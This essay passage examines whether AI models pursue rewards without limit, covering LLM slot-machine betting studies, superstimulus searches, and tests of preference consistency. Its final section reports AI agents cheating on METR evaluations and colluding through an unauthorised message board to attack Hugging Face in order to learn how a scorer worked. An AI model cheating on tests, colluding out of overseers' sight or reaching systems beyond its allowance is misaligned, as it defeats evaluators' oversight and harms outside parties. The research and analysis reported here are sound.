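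When the rules fixed every bet at $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of its games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rates ranged from 5% to 72%. Bigger bets explain only part of the increase. Lee and colleagues also compared a fixed bet with a choice of any bet up to the same amount, and on average the three models they tested went bankrupt more often when they could choose.

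They then gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one extra freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The rules set a $70 bet every round | 2% |
| The model picks a bet of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to its whole balance every round | 80% |

The jump comes when the model can change its bet after a loss, which is when human gamblers chase their losses. But the rules may explain part of it. A player who loses $70 out of $100 can't make another $70 bet, which may be one reason games with fixed bets ended early. In a similar comparison with 100 games for each rule, LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of the fixed-bet games, so the gap also reflects whether it started playing.

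A second experiment offered three losing investments and a safe exit. Asking a model to set its own profit goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling it to maximize its reward made almost no difference. A target can make reckless bets sensible, even though one might expect it to restrain an agent more than an instruction to maximize would. Suppose a player at the slot machine has $100 and cares only about reaching $300. If she bets everything at once, she has a 30% chance of succeeding. If she makes $10 bets until she reaches $300 or runs out of money, her chance is only about 8%. An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a target should therefore prefer the riskier gamble, and models with goals did choose the riskiest investment more often.

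That reasoning doesn't explain why the models raised their targets. They did so in roughly half of the games with a goal prompt, compared with 11–17% of the games without one. When Lee and colleagues count only goals that a model stated outright, the figures are 25–37% with a goal prompt and about zero without. An aspiration level can't give an agent a stopping point if it keeps rising, as it does for a person who chases the feeling of her first gain.

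Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that the gambling results also come partly from models continuing their own past patterns. Lee and colleagues tested a similar idea by showing models an example game in which the player kept raising the bets. The example increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so imitation seems to explain little. However, one example is a weaker influence than a long record of a model's own bets.

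They also changed the internal activity of the two models whose weights are public, LLaMA and Gemma. They calculated the average difference between each model's internal state before bold bets and before cautious ones. Adding that difference made the models bet more, and removing it made them bet less. This shows that an internal state drives the betting, but not that the model seeks out that state, so the experiment is closer to putting an electrode in a rat's brain than to offering the rat a drug.

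Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe the pattern of choices, and don't claim that the models feel any craving. The 80% bankruptcy rate also isn't comparable with the 16% of online casino players who have a gambling problem, because those players lose their own money over months, while a model has no money of its own at stake and starts each game afresh.

### Searching for the strongest stimulus

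Tinbergen built his red rod by hand, but researchers can now automate the search for a superstimulus. Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety did this in a 2026 study, *AI wellbeing*, by searching for the text that a model most prefers. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a reversed version of their method, which searches for the text that a model likes least. A small model writes pieces of text, and the model under test compares each with a few reference items and chooses between them. The small model earns a reward when its text ranks as the least preferred.

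Such a search can show whether a model's preference keeps rising beyond the inputs it normally receives, as the gull chick's did. But a choice between two items shows only which one the model prefers, not by how much, so a text that beats every reference item might be only slightly more attractive than the best of them. The optimizer's curse also applies, since a search through thousands of texts will turn up some that win because of a quirk in how the question is worded.

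Even if a text is a superstimulus for a model, the model might not look for it. Here an outside program searches for the texts, as a food company does for shoppers. To test whether a model would seek them out, researchers would have to let it choose between doing its work and producing such texts for itself, and then make the texts steadily easier to get.

### Whether a model's choices fit together

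If a model's preferences conflict, no single outcome ranks highest for it, so it is hard to say what pushing those preferences to an extreme would mean. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested for consistency by asking models to choose between outcomes and checking whether a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score, could explain their choices. The researchers found that the answers of more capable models fitted better, and concluded that these models form value systems of their own and that correcting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

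A model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A fails the test, because no set of scores can explain its choices. The three questions have eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are circular in this way, so a model that answered at random would fail a quarter of the time. A failure rate well below that is evidence of some order in the answers.

The order in models' preferences may come partly from how the questions are asked, though. In a 2025 paper on the cultural values of language models, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models expressed were highly unstable when questions were presented differently. A utility function fitted to one wording may therefore fail to predict the answers to another.

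People's choices also change with wording. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% of students chose the programme with a certain outcome, but only 22% did when the same results were described as deaths. So being swayed by wording doesn't distinguish models from people, and it doesn't show that models have no values.

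Consistent preferences also needn't be extreme. Someone who always prefers ice cream with 15% sugar to any sweeter or less sweet kind is perfectly consistent, and their preference peaks at a moderate amount. *Utility Engineering* therefore weakens the view that learned values are only a bundle of situational habits, which is part of Turner and Pope's case, but it doesn't show that a model's favourite outcome would look grotesque. Its evidence also comes from choices between described outcomes, which may not match what a model does, just as people's answers about meat didn't always match what they ate.

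### Cheating and the attack on Hugging Face

The clearest cases of persistent pursuit come from models working on difficult technical tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the model's estimated limit as 11.3-hour tasks if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

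In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described how OpenAI's agents, while taking a test of hacking ability, spent several days using an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators as saying that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked. Redwood Research, whose researcher took part in the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two reports mostly concern different models.

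These agents come closer to the worrying interpretation than the potato-eaters do, because they pursued a score very ingeniously, by means nobody intended. Their behaviour resembles what Turner calls grader optimization, but it is weaker evidence that they would have pursued more without limit. Much of the message-board activity concerned challenges that SC Media UK describes as "impossible", so even an agent that would have stopped once it passed could have kept searching.

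At least one agent judged that another agent's upload to Hugging Face was malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal shows that some restraint survived in that setting but didn't stop the attack.

These agents had many more options than a model playing a slot machine. They could write software, share discoveries and reach computers outside their test, but they still ran on hardware that people controlled. The two readings disagree about a model that could achieve all its goals without people's help and without the risk that people would stop it, and nobody has yet observed one.
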